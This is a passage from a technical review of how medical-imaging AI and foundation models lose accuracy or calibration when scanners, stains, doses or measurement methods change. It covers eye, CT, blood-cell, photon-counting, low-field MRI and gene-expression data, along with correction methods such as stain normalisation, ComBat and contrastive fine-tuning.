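Guo and colleagues also measured performance by AUC in their comparison of CT, X-ray and MRI, so their results have the same limitation. In two of their CT collections, AUC was about the same whichever manufacturer's scans the network was trained on. They inferred that the visual features needed for the task carry over between scanners. That may well be right, but a threshold still might not carry over.

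Pooling the images from both scanners before calculating AUC does little to reveal the problem. In the one-unit example, suppose that half of the diseased patients and half of the healthy ones were scanned on the new scanner. Some comparisons are now between patients on different scanners, which lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.90. Few readers would notice that drop in a table, although the share of cancers missed on the new scanner has tripled.

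Some tables of sensitivity also hide the problem. A researcher who reports each scanner's sensitivity at 90% specificity, or at its best cutoff, recalculates the threshold for each scanner. A hospital that installs the product with one threshold won't get those results.

A more useful table would show the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of patients flagged for each scanner and software version, all at a threshold fixed before the test. It should also include the number of diseased patients, because with 33 cancers the margin of error on a sensitivity of 82% is about 13 percentage points.

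Calibration needs its own figures. A standard method fits the line

$$\text{log-odds of disease} = \alpha + \beta x$$

to the logits $x$ and the confirmed diagnoses from each scanner. In the one-unit example, the slope $\beta$ is 2 on both scanners, but the intercept $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 2, which makes the shift obvious. A change in prevalence also moves $\alpha$, so the two groups of patients need to have the disease equally often.

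An easier check for tissue slides is to scan the same slides on both machines and report the average change in logit and how many patients' scores cross the threshold. This needs no diagnoses and few slides. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 across slides, for example, 50 slides are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.14. Mammograms can't be checked this way because repeating them would expose women to more radiation.

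## New devices and new laboratory methods beyond tissue slides

Some equipment changes are bigger than a switch to a new slide scanner. A photon-counting CT scanner detects X-rays in a new way, and some laboratory instruments record properties that earlier ones didn't measure.

Another manufacturer's version of a familiar device measures the same properties of the body in nearly the same way, so an encoder's features should still respond to the right things, though their values may shift. A new detector or a much weaker magnet also measures the same properties, but its noise, sharpness and contrast may fall outside the range of the pretraining images. A new kind of measurement records a property that the old device did not. The encoder can then contribute only general features, such as edges and textures, and whatever else the new data share with the old. This last case is closest to the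 quick adaptation to new assays and imaging techniques that Bommasani and colleagues called for in 2021.

### Eye scans

RETFound, the best-known foundation model for eyes, consists of two separate encoders. According to *FunduSegmenter* (2025), one was trained on 904,170 photographs of the retina and the other on 736,442 optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which use reflected light to show the retina's layers in cross-section.

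*Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation* (2025) compares RETFound with three networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, using several outside test sets. RETFound was consistently better at detecting diseases elsewhere in the body from retinal photographs, especially with few fine-tuning images. It still lost accuracy on outside data, most of all across ethnic groups. Because the patients differed, the comparison doesn't show how a new camera alone would affect accuracy. The best-known eye-scan tool to move to a second device dates from 2018 and did not use a foundation model.

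Ultra-widefield cameras are a bigger change. A conventional retinal camera covers 30 to 60 degrees, while the Optomap covers up to 200 degrees, or about 80% of the retina. Its images are often 4,000 pixels wide. Shrinking one to the 224 pixels that many encoders accept reduces a haemorrhage 18 pixels wide to a single pixel.

Gong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging*, tested which kind of pretraining carries over best by comparing encoders of the same design and size, all pretrained on ImageNet. They reduced each image only to 1,024 pixels, cut it into 25 overlapping patches, and ran the patches through a frozen encoder. They then trained a small network to combine the embeddings and assign one of five grades of diabetic eye disease. Encoders pretrained with labels, or by matching altered views of the same picture,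 did better than one pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches. Fine-tuning part of the encoder removed much of the difference.

The same pattern may hold for RETFound, which also learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. If it does, a developer who applies RETFound to images from an unfamiliar camera should fine-tune it rather than only train a classifier on top. But Gong and colleagues made their controlled comparison with encoders trained on everyday photographs, and RETFound's training on retinal images could compensate. They also trained and tested their classifiers on ultra-widefield images, so the experiment measures how useful an old encoder is for building a new tool. Handling such images would be harder for a finished tool that had not been trained on them.

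### Chest X-rays and CT

For chest X-rays, little evidence separates the effects of the equipment manufacturer from those of the hospital. Muneer and colleagues write that foundation models can recognise several diseases on X-rays without training on labelled examples, but their accuracy often drops significantly on outside datasets.

The evidence is better for CT because researchers can scan an artificial body, called a phantom, as often as they like. A Swiss team printed one in iodine ink to imitate a liver containing two cysts, a benign growth of blood vessels (a haemangioma) and a metastasis. They scanned it on 13 machines from four manufacturers, at five radiation doses from 1 to 14 milligray. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025), which describes the scans, reports that the images clearly cluster by manufacturer in every type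 of feature examined, although they all show the same object.

Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of CT dose on AI performance*, used these scans to test CT-FM, a foundation model pretrained on 148,000 CT scans. They trained classifiers to tell the four tissue types apart at one dose and tested them at the others. Accuracy was nearly perfect for every pair of doses, both with CT-FM's embeddings and with features from a small conventional network that used about 260,000 weights, compared with CT-FM's 77 million. So robustness on this task did not require pretraining on a huge collection.

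The task was also easy. The phantom contains only six regions of interest, and the same regions and scanners appeared in both the training and test data, so a classifier could succeed by recognising six particular objects. On 140 scans of real patients, CT-FM was modestly better than the small network at identifying organs (96.5% compared with 94.1%), which is much easier than finding a small tumour.

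The phantom study is more informative about how to measure stability. Martín Asiain and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when a feature ranks and spaces the images identically at every dose. CT-FM averaged 0.93, but a classifier could still identify the dose from its embeddings with 65% accuracy, compared with 20% by guessing. They suggest that CT-FM stores information about tissue and dose along different dimensions.

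A simpler possibility is a shift that is the same for all images, which this form of the correlation ignores. If halving the dose added 1 to a feature in every image, the correlation would remain perfect, but the dose would be obvious and a fixed decision threshold could fail. A third network, SwinUNETR, had the highest correlation, 0.95, and still lost accuracy when it moved from high-dose to low-dose images.

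Results on patients are less reassuring than those on the phantom. Aberle, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model from CT*, reconstructed 59 lung-screening scans in six ways, combining three kernels with two slice thicknesses. The features from a pretrained foundation model hardly changed. Their average agreement with the reference version was between 0.937 and 0.984, where 1 means identical values. But the accuracy of classifiers that used these features to separate cancers from harmless nodules varied between versions.

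Small changes in the embedding can evidently affect a classifier's results, but chance may explain some of the variation because only seven of the 56 labelled nodules were cancers. Moving one cancer from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 1/7, or about 0.14.

*REFORM-3D*, a November 2026 benchmark, keeps the scan the same and changes the spacing of its voxels, the small blocks that make up a 3D image. It compares three ways of building spacing into one foundation model, on four datasets that include MRI. On three of the four, the version whose embeddings changed least was not the one whose embeddings were most useful after the spacing changed. The benchmark tests only one acquisition setting, so it can't replace a comparison of MRI manufacturers.

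The scanner can also affect searches for similar cases. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that several CT foundation models performed near chance in a test. It explains that scans with similar embeddings may share a manufacturer, protocol or kernel rather than a disease, and advises clinics to keep searching by keyword.

Conventional AI tools for CT give mixed results across ordinary scanners. Health Imaging's *Commercially available AI tool detects 76% of PE that rads initially missed* reports that a program for finding pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs) performed consistently across dozens of scanner models in more than 1,200 exams. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* found that the reconstruction kernel affected a lung-screening program's sensitivity but not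 its specificity, while slice thickness made little difference. A product can therefore work on many manufacturers' scanners and still depend on a setting that operators might change.

### Blood cells from four collections

Laboratories count each type of white blood cell in a blood smear to look for infections and leukaemia. Microscopes that do this automatically are common, and several foundation models now exist for their images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (August 2026) provides the broadest test of how these models perform on images from unfamiliar equipment.

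The audit covers 15 frozen encoders, some trained on images of blood cells and others on tissue slides, other biomedical images or everyday photographs. For each encoder, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise five types of white blood cell in the Acevedo image collection, which was made with a CellaVision microscope. They then applied each classifier unchanged to three other collections. Matek and MLL23 were made with two other automated systems, and Raabin with a smartphone attached to an ordinary microscope.

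The table gives macro-F1, the average of the five cell types' F1 scores, for six of the encoders and for a small network trained from scratch on Acevedo.

| Model | Pretraining images | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DinoBloom-S | blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| RedDino | blood cells, mainly red | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
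| DINOv2-B | everyday photographs | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon | tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

All 15 encoders scored at least 0.98 on Acevedo. The abstract gives the loss on the other collections as 34 to 72%, but the full results range from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for a small version of DINOv2 on Raabin.

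The ranking of encoders also changed. DinoBloom-L was the best encoder on Acevedo but only tenth on MLL23, where a laboratory that chose it for its home score would have scored 0.15 lower than with RedDino. Part of this may be due to image size, because DinoBloom's default setting is 518 pixels and the audit used 224 for every encoder. At 518 pixels, in a smaller test, DinoBloom-L improved to 0.628 but still trailed both RedDino and DinoBloom-S. The top encoder also changed with other home collections. The researchers tried all 12 pairings of a training and a test collection, and in eight of them the best encoder at home lost its lead.

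The benefit of pretraining varied by test. The small network without pretraining did better than ten of the 15 encoders on Matek, but worse than all of them on MLL23 and Raabin. Pretraining on blood cells had no consistent advantage over pretraining on everyday photographs.

On MLL23, the classifier recognised only 16 to 20% of lymphocytes with the two larger DinoBloom encoders and labelled most of the rest as neutrophils. This error could hide leukaemias that produce too many lymphocytes. DINOv2-B's classifier recognised 82% of lymphocytes on the same images. The wrong answers also came with high confidence. The average gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy grew from 0.4 percentage points on Acevedo to 35 points elsewhere.

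This failure resembles the results on tissue slides in many ways. A linear classifier could identify the collection from the embeddings with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the cell type, even when every collection had the same mix of cells. But how easily it could identify the collection was almost unrelated to how much accuracy an encoder lost (rank correlation −0.09), as Aubreville also found for dividing cells. Artificial stain changes did not reliably predict failure either, since DinoBloom's embeddings withstood them but still failed on the real images from MLL23.

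The researchers tested whether the classifiers were relying on traces of the equipment by removing the three directions along which the collections differed most and retraining. Macro-F1 on the other collections rose by 0.063 on average, with no loss on Acevedo. The gain was 0.145 for the small DINOv2 but only 0.01 to 0.05 for the DinoBloom encoders. Equipment traces that are easy to remove therefore explain some of the performance loss overall, but little of it for the DinoBloom encoders.

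DinoBloom's poor results are more surprising because its developers pretrained it on Matek, Raabin and MLL23. Pretraining on one microscope's images doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on another microscope's images will work on the first's. The pretraining may still have helped, but there is no version of DinoBloom pretrained without those collections to compare it with.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the small DINOv2 on labelled Matek cells, then trained a new classifier on Acevedo as before. Macro-F1 rose from 0.497 to 0.778 on Matek and from 0.614 to 0.761 on MLL23, which they had not used for fine-tuning. Some of the gain must therefore come from learning about white blood cells in general rather than about one microscope.

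The collections come from different laboratories and use different stains, so the audit measures the combined effect of the differences between laboratories. Imaging the same smears on several microscopes would show how much of that effect comes from the equipment.

### Photon-counting CT

In an ordinary CT scanner, a crystal turns X-rays into visible light, and a sensor measures the total light over a short interval. *Understanding Photon-Counting CT* explains that this measurement adds up the energy of all the photons and includes electronic noise. A photon-counting detector uses a semiconductor to turn each X-ray photon into its own electrical pulse. The height of the pulse indicates the photon's energy, so the detector can sort photons into energy ranges and ignore tiny pulses that are only noise.

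This changes contrast even if nothing else does. Suppose a beam has 100 photons of 40 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and 100 of 80 keV. A blood vessel filled with iodine dye lets through 50 of the first group and 80 of the second. The ordinary detector measures total energy:

$$\frac{50 \times 40 + 80 \times 80}{100 \times 40 + 100 \times 80} = \frac{8{,}400}{12{,}000} = 70\%$$

If the photon-counting detector gives each photon equal weight, it measures $130/200 = 65\%$. The vessel blocks 35% of the signal instead of 30%, so it stands out more. In practice, software can combine the energy ranges in many ways, and the choice affects how bright the dye looks.

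The new detectors also produce sharper images and often need less radiation. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites dose reductions of about 18 to 44% for some abdominal scans at comparable image quality. It also lists distortions that the detectors introduce. One photon's charge can spread over neighbouring pixels, and photons that arrive too close together can merge into one pulse.

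The better images from photon-counting CT should help radiologists but may not help a model trained on ordinary CT. Of three studies that tested existing software on photon-counting scans, one found worse performance, one found no difference and one found mixed results. None describes its software as an adapted foundation model.

In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Photon counting detector CT on AI Performance* (2025), Xi, Batra and colleagues studied 756 exams at an American cancer centre that had both photon-counting and conventional CT scanners. The AI's sensitivity for pulmonary embolisms was 26 percentage points lower on the photon-counting scanner (95% confidence interval 7 to 45 points). Its specificity did not change significantly.

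The two machines had scanned different patients, so Xi and colleagues reweighted the data. They used age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity and urgency to estimate each patient's probability $p$ of being scanned on the new machine. In the standard form of this method, each patient scanned on the old machine has a weight of $p/(1-p)$, so someone with a 75% chance of being scanned on the new machine counts three times. This weighting makes the old machine's patients resemble the new one's.

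The weighting can't correct for differences in the clots themselves. If sharper images allowed radiologists to report smaller clots, the AI would have a harder set to find. For example, suppose it detects 90% of large clots and 40% of small ones. If small clots rise from 10% to 40% of those reported, its overall sensitivity falls from 85% to 70%, even though it detects clots of each size as well as before. The new scanner also used 31% less radiation, so the detector may not be responsible for the whole loss. Even so, a loss near 26 points is serious enough for a hospital to check its own embolism software before relying on it with a new scanner.

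HeartFlow's software for heart scans was more stable. It measures fatty and calcified deposits in the coronary arteries and estimates how much they restrict blood flow. HCPLive's *Photon-Counting CT Plaque Analysis Consistent With Energy-Integrating Detector CT* reports on a study of 10,412 patients, mostly from six hospitals that switched scanners in 2024 or 2025. The researchers compared scans from the 180 days before and after each switch and found no significant difference in any of the main measurements.

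With so many patients, a consistent shift should have shown up. If about half were scanned on each type of machine, the study could detect a difference of roughly 5% of a standard deviation. But it compared the software's outputs between two groups of patients and didn't check each patient's output against a correct answer, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The result is also slightly puzzling. Calcium usually looks larger on CT than it is, and the cardiologist Ron Blankstein told HCPLive that photon-counting CT reduces this effect, so one would expect measured calcified plaque to fall. Perhaps the hospitals adjusted the new images to look like the old ones, or the software already corrected for the effect.

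A Zurich study of lung disease had mixed results when it applied a program trained on ordinary CT to photon-counting CT. *Study Looks at Combining PCCT and Lung Texture Analysis for Evaluating ILD* (Hall, 2025) describes the study, which compared two groups of 93 patients, one scanned on each type of machine. The AUC for detecting scarring and inflammation of the lungs was 0.846 with photon-counting CT, at a 70% lower dose, and 0.772 with ordinary CT. For honeycombing, a pattern of small cysts in badly scarred lungs, it was 0.882 and 0.733. But for disease affecting more than a fifth of the lungs, the program did worse with photon-counting CT (0.842 compared with 0.97). The researchers suggest that its training on ordinary CT and differences between the patients may have contributed. With 93 patients per group, the seven-point difference for scarring and inflammation could also be chance.

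It is harder to predict how foundation models will perform on these scanners. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* compared ten frozen CT encoders on three collections of chest scans and found that a finding's size and contrast mattered more than the encoder's architecture. Stronger contrast from a photon-counting detector could therefore help, but finer detail may not, because whole-scan embeddings tend to lose small findings.

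### Portable low-field MRI

Portable MRI scanners use much weaker magnets than hospital machines, which makes them cheaper and lets staff wheel them to a patient's bed. A common model has a field of 0.064 tesla, about 23 times weaker than a standard 1.5-tesla machine. The magnetisation of the hydrogen nuclei is proportional to the field, and so is the frequency at which they induce a voltage in the receiving coil. The raw signal is therefore about $23^2$, or more than 500, times weaker. Noise is also lower, which makes up for part of the loss.

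Averaging $N$ scans improves the signal-to-noise ratio only by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so a twentyfold improvement would take 400 scans. Low-field scanners instead rely on larger voxels. A voxel of 1.6 by 1.6 by 5 millimetres contains 12.8 times as much tissue as a 1-millimetre cube and gives 12.8 times the signal, but small lesions blur into their surroundings.

Contrast also changes, because $T_1$ is shorter in a weak field. In the earlier spin-echo example, one brain tissue was 38% brighter than the other at the shorter timings. If their $T_1$ values fell from 600 and 1,000 milliseconds to 275 and 330 and everything else stayed the same, the difference would shrink to about 3%. The operator has to choose new timings to restore the contrast, and the resulting image may not match anything in a model's training data.

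Developers have mostly responded with tools made for these images. *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (2025) uses domain randomisation, which trains a network on images with randomly varied properties to make it less dependent on any particular scanner. *Asymmetric Paired-Annotation Learning for Multi-Structure ULF Pediatric Brain MRI Segmentation* (2026) also deals with outlining children's brain structures, on ultra-low-field scans. Both are specialised segmentation methods, so they don't show how well a general MRI foundation model's embeddings would work on a portable scanner.

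MRI scanners with very strong magnets cause similar problems. *GOUHFI* (2025) reports that brain-outlining tools designed for 1.5 or 3 tesla usually give unsatisfactory results on ultra-high-field images. It introduces a tool trained with domain randomisation, which handled seven datasets with different contrasts and resolutions without retraining. This is encouraging for outlining brain anatomy, where the shape of each structure is a strong clue, but the same training may not help with faint lesions.

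### Data that measure something new

OCT angiography shows that a device's name is a poor guide to what will carry over. It scans the same spot several times in quick succession and maps what changes between scans, which is mostly moving blood. The hardware is similar to that of ordinary OCT, but it produces a front-view map of the retina's blood vessels.

*Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025) fine-tuned RETFound to recognise diabetic eye disease and found that the encoder pretrained on retinal photographs did better than the OCT encoder, which might have seemed the better starting point. This is probably because retinal photographs, like the study's images, show the vessels from the front. The images' appearance seems to have mattered more than how the machine produced them.

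Stimulated Raman histology is a newer kind of microscopy for surgery. Two lasers make chemical bonds in fresh, unstained tissue vibrate, and the response shows where there is fat and protein. Surgeons get an image within minutes, and software can colour it to look like a stained slide. In *Foundation models for fast, label-free detection of glioma infiltration*, Kondepudi and colleagues (2024) pretrained an encoder on about 4 million of these images and fine-tuned it to detect brain tumour left behind during surgery. Its average AUC was 0.92 in 220 patients from several hospitals. Because the encoder was pretrained on Raman images, this strong result doesn't show whether one pretrained on stained slides, such as UNI, would have helped.

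The problem is clearest in gene-expression data. Cells copy the genes they are using into RNA, and counting the copies shows what each cell is doing. The usual method separates the cells, then measures thousands of genes in each. Foundation models such as Geneformer and scGPT learned from tens of millions of separated cells. Spatial methods leave the cells in place, so they also show which cells are neighbours, but many measure only a few hundred chosen genes.

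The smaller gene panel changes the input to Geneformer, which represents each cell as a list of genes ranked by activity. A gene ranked 2,000th among 20,000 might rank 30th in the same cell when the instrument measures only 300. The lack of information about neighbouring cells is a more basic problem. An encoder that receives only RNA counts must give two cells with identical counts the same embedding, even if one lies inside a tumour and the other at its edge. In practice, a cell's counts contain some information about its location, because its surroundings affect which genes it uses.

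To test how much of this information a model can learn, Tejada-Lapuerta, Schaar and colleagues (2025) pretrained Nicheformer on about 57 million separated cells and 53 million cells measured in place. They then had it predict features of a cell's surroundings, such as the mix of neighbouring cell types, from the cell's own gene activity. They found that models trained only on separated cells failed to capture the complexity of these surroundings, even with more training data.

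Even on separated cells, pretraining doesn't always beat simple methods. Kedzierska and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, used Geneformer and scGPT without fine-tuning to group cells by type. Both often did worse than selecting the genes that vary most between cells. Fine-tuning might have changed that, but researchers often use such models to explore unlabelled data. A fair test on a new technology would therefore compare the pretrained model with two baselines, the most variable genes and the same network trained only on the new data.

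## Retraining the foundation model to ignore the scanner

Removing the scanner's influence from an encoder could improve every clinical model that shares it. Some methods adjust the image before the encoder processes it, or the embedding afterwards. Others retrain the encoder on scans of the same tissue from several machines.

### Adjusting the colours

Stain normalisation makes every slide look as though the same laboratory had stained it. It starts from the earlier formula for light passing through dyed tissue. Taking logarithms gives

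$$-\ln\frac{I_c}{L_c} = h\,a_c + e\,b_c$$

Each pixel has three colour channels, so there are three of these equations for two unknown amounts of dye, $h$ and $e$. Macenko's method, one of the best known, estimates the dye colours $a_c$ and $b_c$ from the slide itself and solves for $h$ and $e$. It then recomputes the pixel with the dye colours of a reference slide.

Stain normalisation needs no labels or retraining, but every future slide has to go through it. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) reports that current encoders' embeddings depended heavily on the individual slide. Stain normalisation also changed the embeddings, which the paper treats as a sign of limited robustness. An encoder that ignored the stain would give the same embedding before and after normalisation.

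*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that correcting the colours doesn't correct a scanner's optics, resolution or file compression. The result also depends on the reference slide, and according to *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma*, extreme stains can lead to over-correction that damages the shapes in the image. Some versions of the method also rescale the amounts of dye to match the reference, which can remove a sign of disease, because a tumour packed with nuclei contains more hematoxylin.

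### ComBat and its main danger

Statisticians developed ComBat to remove differences between batches of gene-expression data. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* notes that such methods work on tables of numbers, which limits their direct use on slides. Embeddings are tables of numbers, however, so ComBat can be applied to them. For one embedding entry, it assumes that tile $j$ from hospital $i$ has the value

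$$z_{ij} = \alpha + \beta y_{ij} + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall average, $y_{ij}$ is a known property such as the diagnosis, $\gamma_i$ is the hospital's shift in location, $\delta_i$ is its change in scale and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. ComBat estimates these quantities and removes the hospital's part:

$$z^*_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \alpha - \beta y_{ij} - \gamma_i}{\delta_i} + \alpha + \beta y_{ij}$$

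It also pulls each entry's estimated shift towards the hospital's average across all entries, which makes the estimates more stable when a hospital has supplied few images.

ComBat can remove information about the disease when hospital and disease are correlated. Suppose an entry is 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, regardless of the hospital. If 80% of hospital A's tiles show tumour and only 20% of hospital B's do, the entry averages 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. If the developer leaves the diagnosis out of the formula, ComBat treats this difference as a hospital effect and removes it.

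| Tile | Before ComBat | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 1 | 0.7 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 0 | −0.3 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 1 | 1.3 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 0 | 0.3 |

The correction has created a hospital effect where there was none. The gap between a tumour tile from hospital A and a healthy tile from hospital B has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. When the two classes are the same size and so are the two hospitals, the corrected gap is $1 - V$, where $V$ is the strength of the link between class and hospital, so the gap is zero when one hospital supplies all the tumours. Including the diagnosis in the correction solves the problem if each hospital supplied both classes, but a hospital without confirmed diagnoses can't do this.

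Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested repairs that leave the encoder unchanged, including batch correction of its embeddings, in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, the preprint of the PathoROB study. Choosing more robust encoders and applying these repairs "considerably reduced (but did not yet eliminate)" the risk of diagnostic errors. This statement covers both measures, so it doesn't show how much the repairs alone contributed.

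*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* instead uses adversarial training to remove information that identifies the hospital from the embedding. It describes a trade-off between removing this information and keeping the embedding useful for diagnosis.

### The same tissue on seven scanners

ComBat has to estimate the hospital's effect by comparing different patients. Scanning the same tissue on several machines avoids this problem. The public dataset PLISM covers 46 types of human tissue, cut into thin consecutive sections, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven slide scanners. Researchers have aligned the resulting 91 images and cut each into the same 16,278 tiles.

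A matching pair is two tiles from the same location in two of the 91 images. If only the scanner differs, both tiles show the same cells. If the stain differs, the tiles come from neighbouring sections, so they show the same tissue but different individual cells.

SPECTRA, the method that *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduced in November 2026, trains LoRA matrices on these pairs. They add 3 to 4% to the number of weights. For each training step, the program picks two combinations of scanner and stain and 900 locations. The encoder has to match each tile in the first image to the same location among the 900 tiles of the second. In simplified form, the loss for location $i$ is

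$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{900} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\tau}}$$

where $q_i$ is the tile's embedding in the first image, $k_j$ is the embedding of location $j$ in the second, and both have length 1. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07. The fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the correct tile. No diagnoses are needed.

All 900 candidates come from the same scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner doesn't help to find the match, and it makes the search harder. Suppose a share $t$ of an embedding's squared length describes the tissue and the rest describes the scanner. If different tissues have nothing in common and neither do different scanners, the dot product is $t$ for the correct tile and 0 for the 899 wrong ones. The correct tile then gets a probability of 99.9% with $t = 1$, but only 58% with $t = 0.5$. Training can therefore lower the loss by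 replacing information about the scanner with information about the tissue.

The wrong tiles are also necessary, because if the loss only rewarded similar embeddings for matching tiles, the encoder could minimise it by giving every tile the same embedding.

The training was short. The researchers checked the robustness index every 50 steps and kept versions from steps 100 to 200, before the encoder had processed every training tile once.

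### Two methods with similar scores

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, which the company Waiv released in July 2026, applied one fine-tuning recipe to ten encoders. The encoders' average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. This index measures whether the tiles that an encoder represents most similarly share a tissue type rather than a hospital. Five of the ten were also among the seven encoders that the SPECTRA researchers fine-tuned.

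| Encoder | July recipe | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.470 → 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.757 → 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.759 → 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.800 → 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.861 → 0.909 |

Four of the five models ended at about 0.9 with either method. The original Phikon did much worse, rising only from 0.476 to 0.630 with the July recipe. The SPECTRA scores are biased upward because the researchers used the same index to choose which version to keep. The bias is probably small, since changing the training settings moved the index by no more than 0.03, while the method itself raised it by 0.048 to 0.366.

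Waiv's researchers report no trade-off between robustness and performance. That is true on average, although H0-mini, for instance, got slightly worse at classifying tiles, and calibration error rose for five of the ten encoders. The researchers' headline gain of 43% in performance comes from a score based on rankings, and the underlying results improved much less. The average over 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, and the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

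A bigger problem is that nobody outside Waiv can repeat the work. SPECTRA points out that, as of September 2026, Waiv's paper still didn't give the loss function, the training images or how Waiv built its pairs. Waiv has released two of the ten fine-tuned encoders, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k), so others can at least test those.

### Were the test scanners new?

Waiv's researchers plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings from the three hospitals that used the same 3DHistech scanner formed a single cluster. Those from the other two hospitals, one using a Hamamatsu scanner and the other a Philips, formed separate clusters. Because the three hospitals had each prepared their own slides, this is good evidence that much of the trace a hospital left in the embeddings came from its scanner.

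After fine-tuning, the tiles clustered by tissue type, tumour or healthy, rather than by hospital. Agreement between the clusters and the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while agreement with the diagnosis rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. But different hospitals can use the same scanner model, and without a list of the training images it's impossible to tell whether the encoder had already learned from the same three scanner models.

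In a clearer test, SPECTRA kept two of the seven scanners and three of the 13 stains out of training, then asked each encoder to find a tile's match among 256 candidates. When only the scanner differed, fine-tuning raised the seven encoders' accuracy from 75–98% to more than 99%. When only the stain differed, accuracy rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

Not all of these comparisons involved a new scanner, because a familiar scanner with a new stain also counted as a new combination. The design implies 73 scanner comparisons, of which 30 were between two scanners from the training set. Including those 30 can't have masked a large failure in the other 43. The lowest of the seven overall averages was 99.1%, so the other 43 must average at least 98.5% even if the 30 all scored 100%.

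The test was also limited because the tissue was the same as in training and both new scanners, a Leica Aperio GT450 and a Hamamatsu S210, came from manufacturers whose other models were in the training set. A scanner from a manufacturer not represented in the training set would be a harder test.

### An offset that looks easy to remove

The evidence that a scanner mostly shifts the whole cloud of embeddings comes from 225 colorectal-cancer tiles in PLISM, all with the same stain. Waiv's researchers ran all seven scanners' images of these tiles through the original H-optimus-0 and plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. If this shift were the only effect, subtracting each scanner's average embedding would remove it, and nobody would need to retrain the encoder.

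They then tested retrieval on SCORPION, another dataset, which has 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. For a small patch of tissue in one scan, they searched for the same patch in a scan from a different machine, where the wrong answers included the patches next to it. They repeated the search with features from each successive layer of H-optimus-0. The original encoder matched patches reliably only in its last few layers and scored 0.91 out of 1 at the final layer. The fine-tuned encoder reached comparable results about eight layers earlier and scored 0.99 at the final layer.

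The paper argues from this experiment that correcting the final embeddings isn't enough. That is plausible, because a plot of two directions doesn't show the others, and a single offset can't correct an effect that depends on the tissue. Blur, for example, probably changes a tile full of small nuclei more than a tile of fat. But while the experiment shows that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers, it doesn't show that those changes were necessary. A direct test would be to subtract each scanner's average embedding from the original embeddings and repeat the search, but the paper doesn't report one.

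### Strong augmentation without matched scans

Few laboratories have the same slides scanned on several machines. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, tried to do without them by simulating the differences. They took ordinary lung-cancer slides, altered the hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness much more than usual, and trained the encoder to give altered versions of a tile similar embeddings. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and the direction of each set of weights separately:

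$$W' = m\,\frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert}$$

Training changes the size $m$ as well as $A$ and $B$.

Bøe and colleagues measured the result by dividing tile embeddings from three collections into 200 clusters and calculating what share of each cluster came from its most common collection. For Phikon, the average share fell from 0.986 to between 0.567 and 0.596, depending on which collection they used for training. For Virchow2, it fell from 0.632 to between 0.501 and 0.573. Perfectly mixed clusters would score about 0.49, not the one third that they give as the ideal, because they took 100 tiles from every slide and one collection supplied 498 of the 1,020 slides. The best Virchow2 result is therefore close to the lowest possible score.

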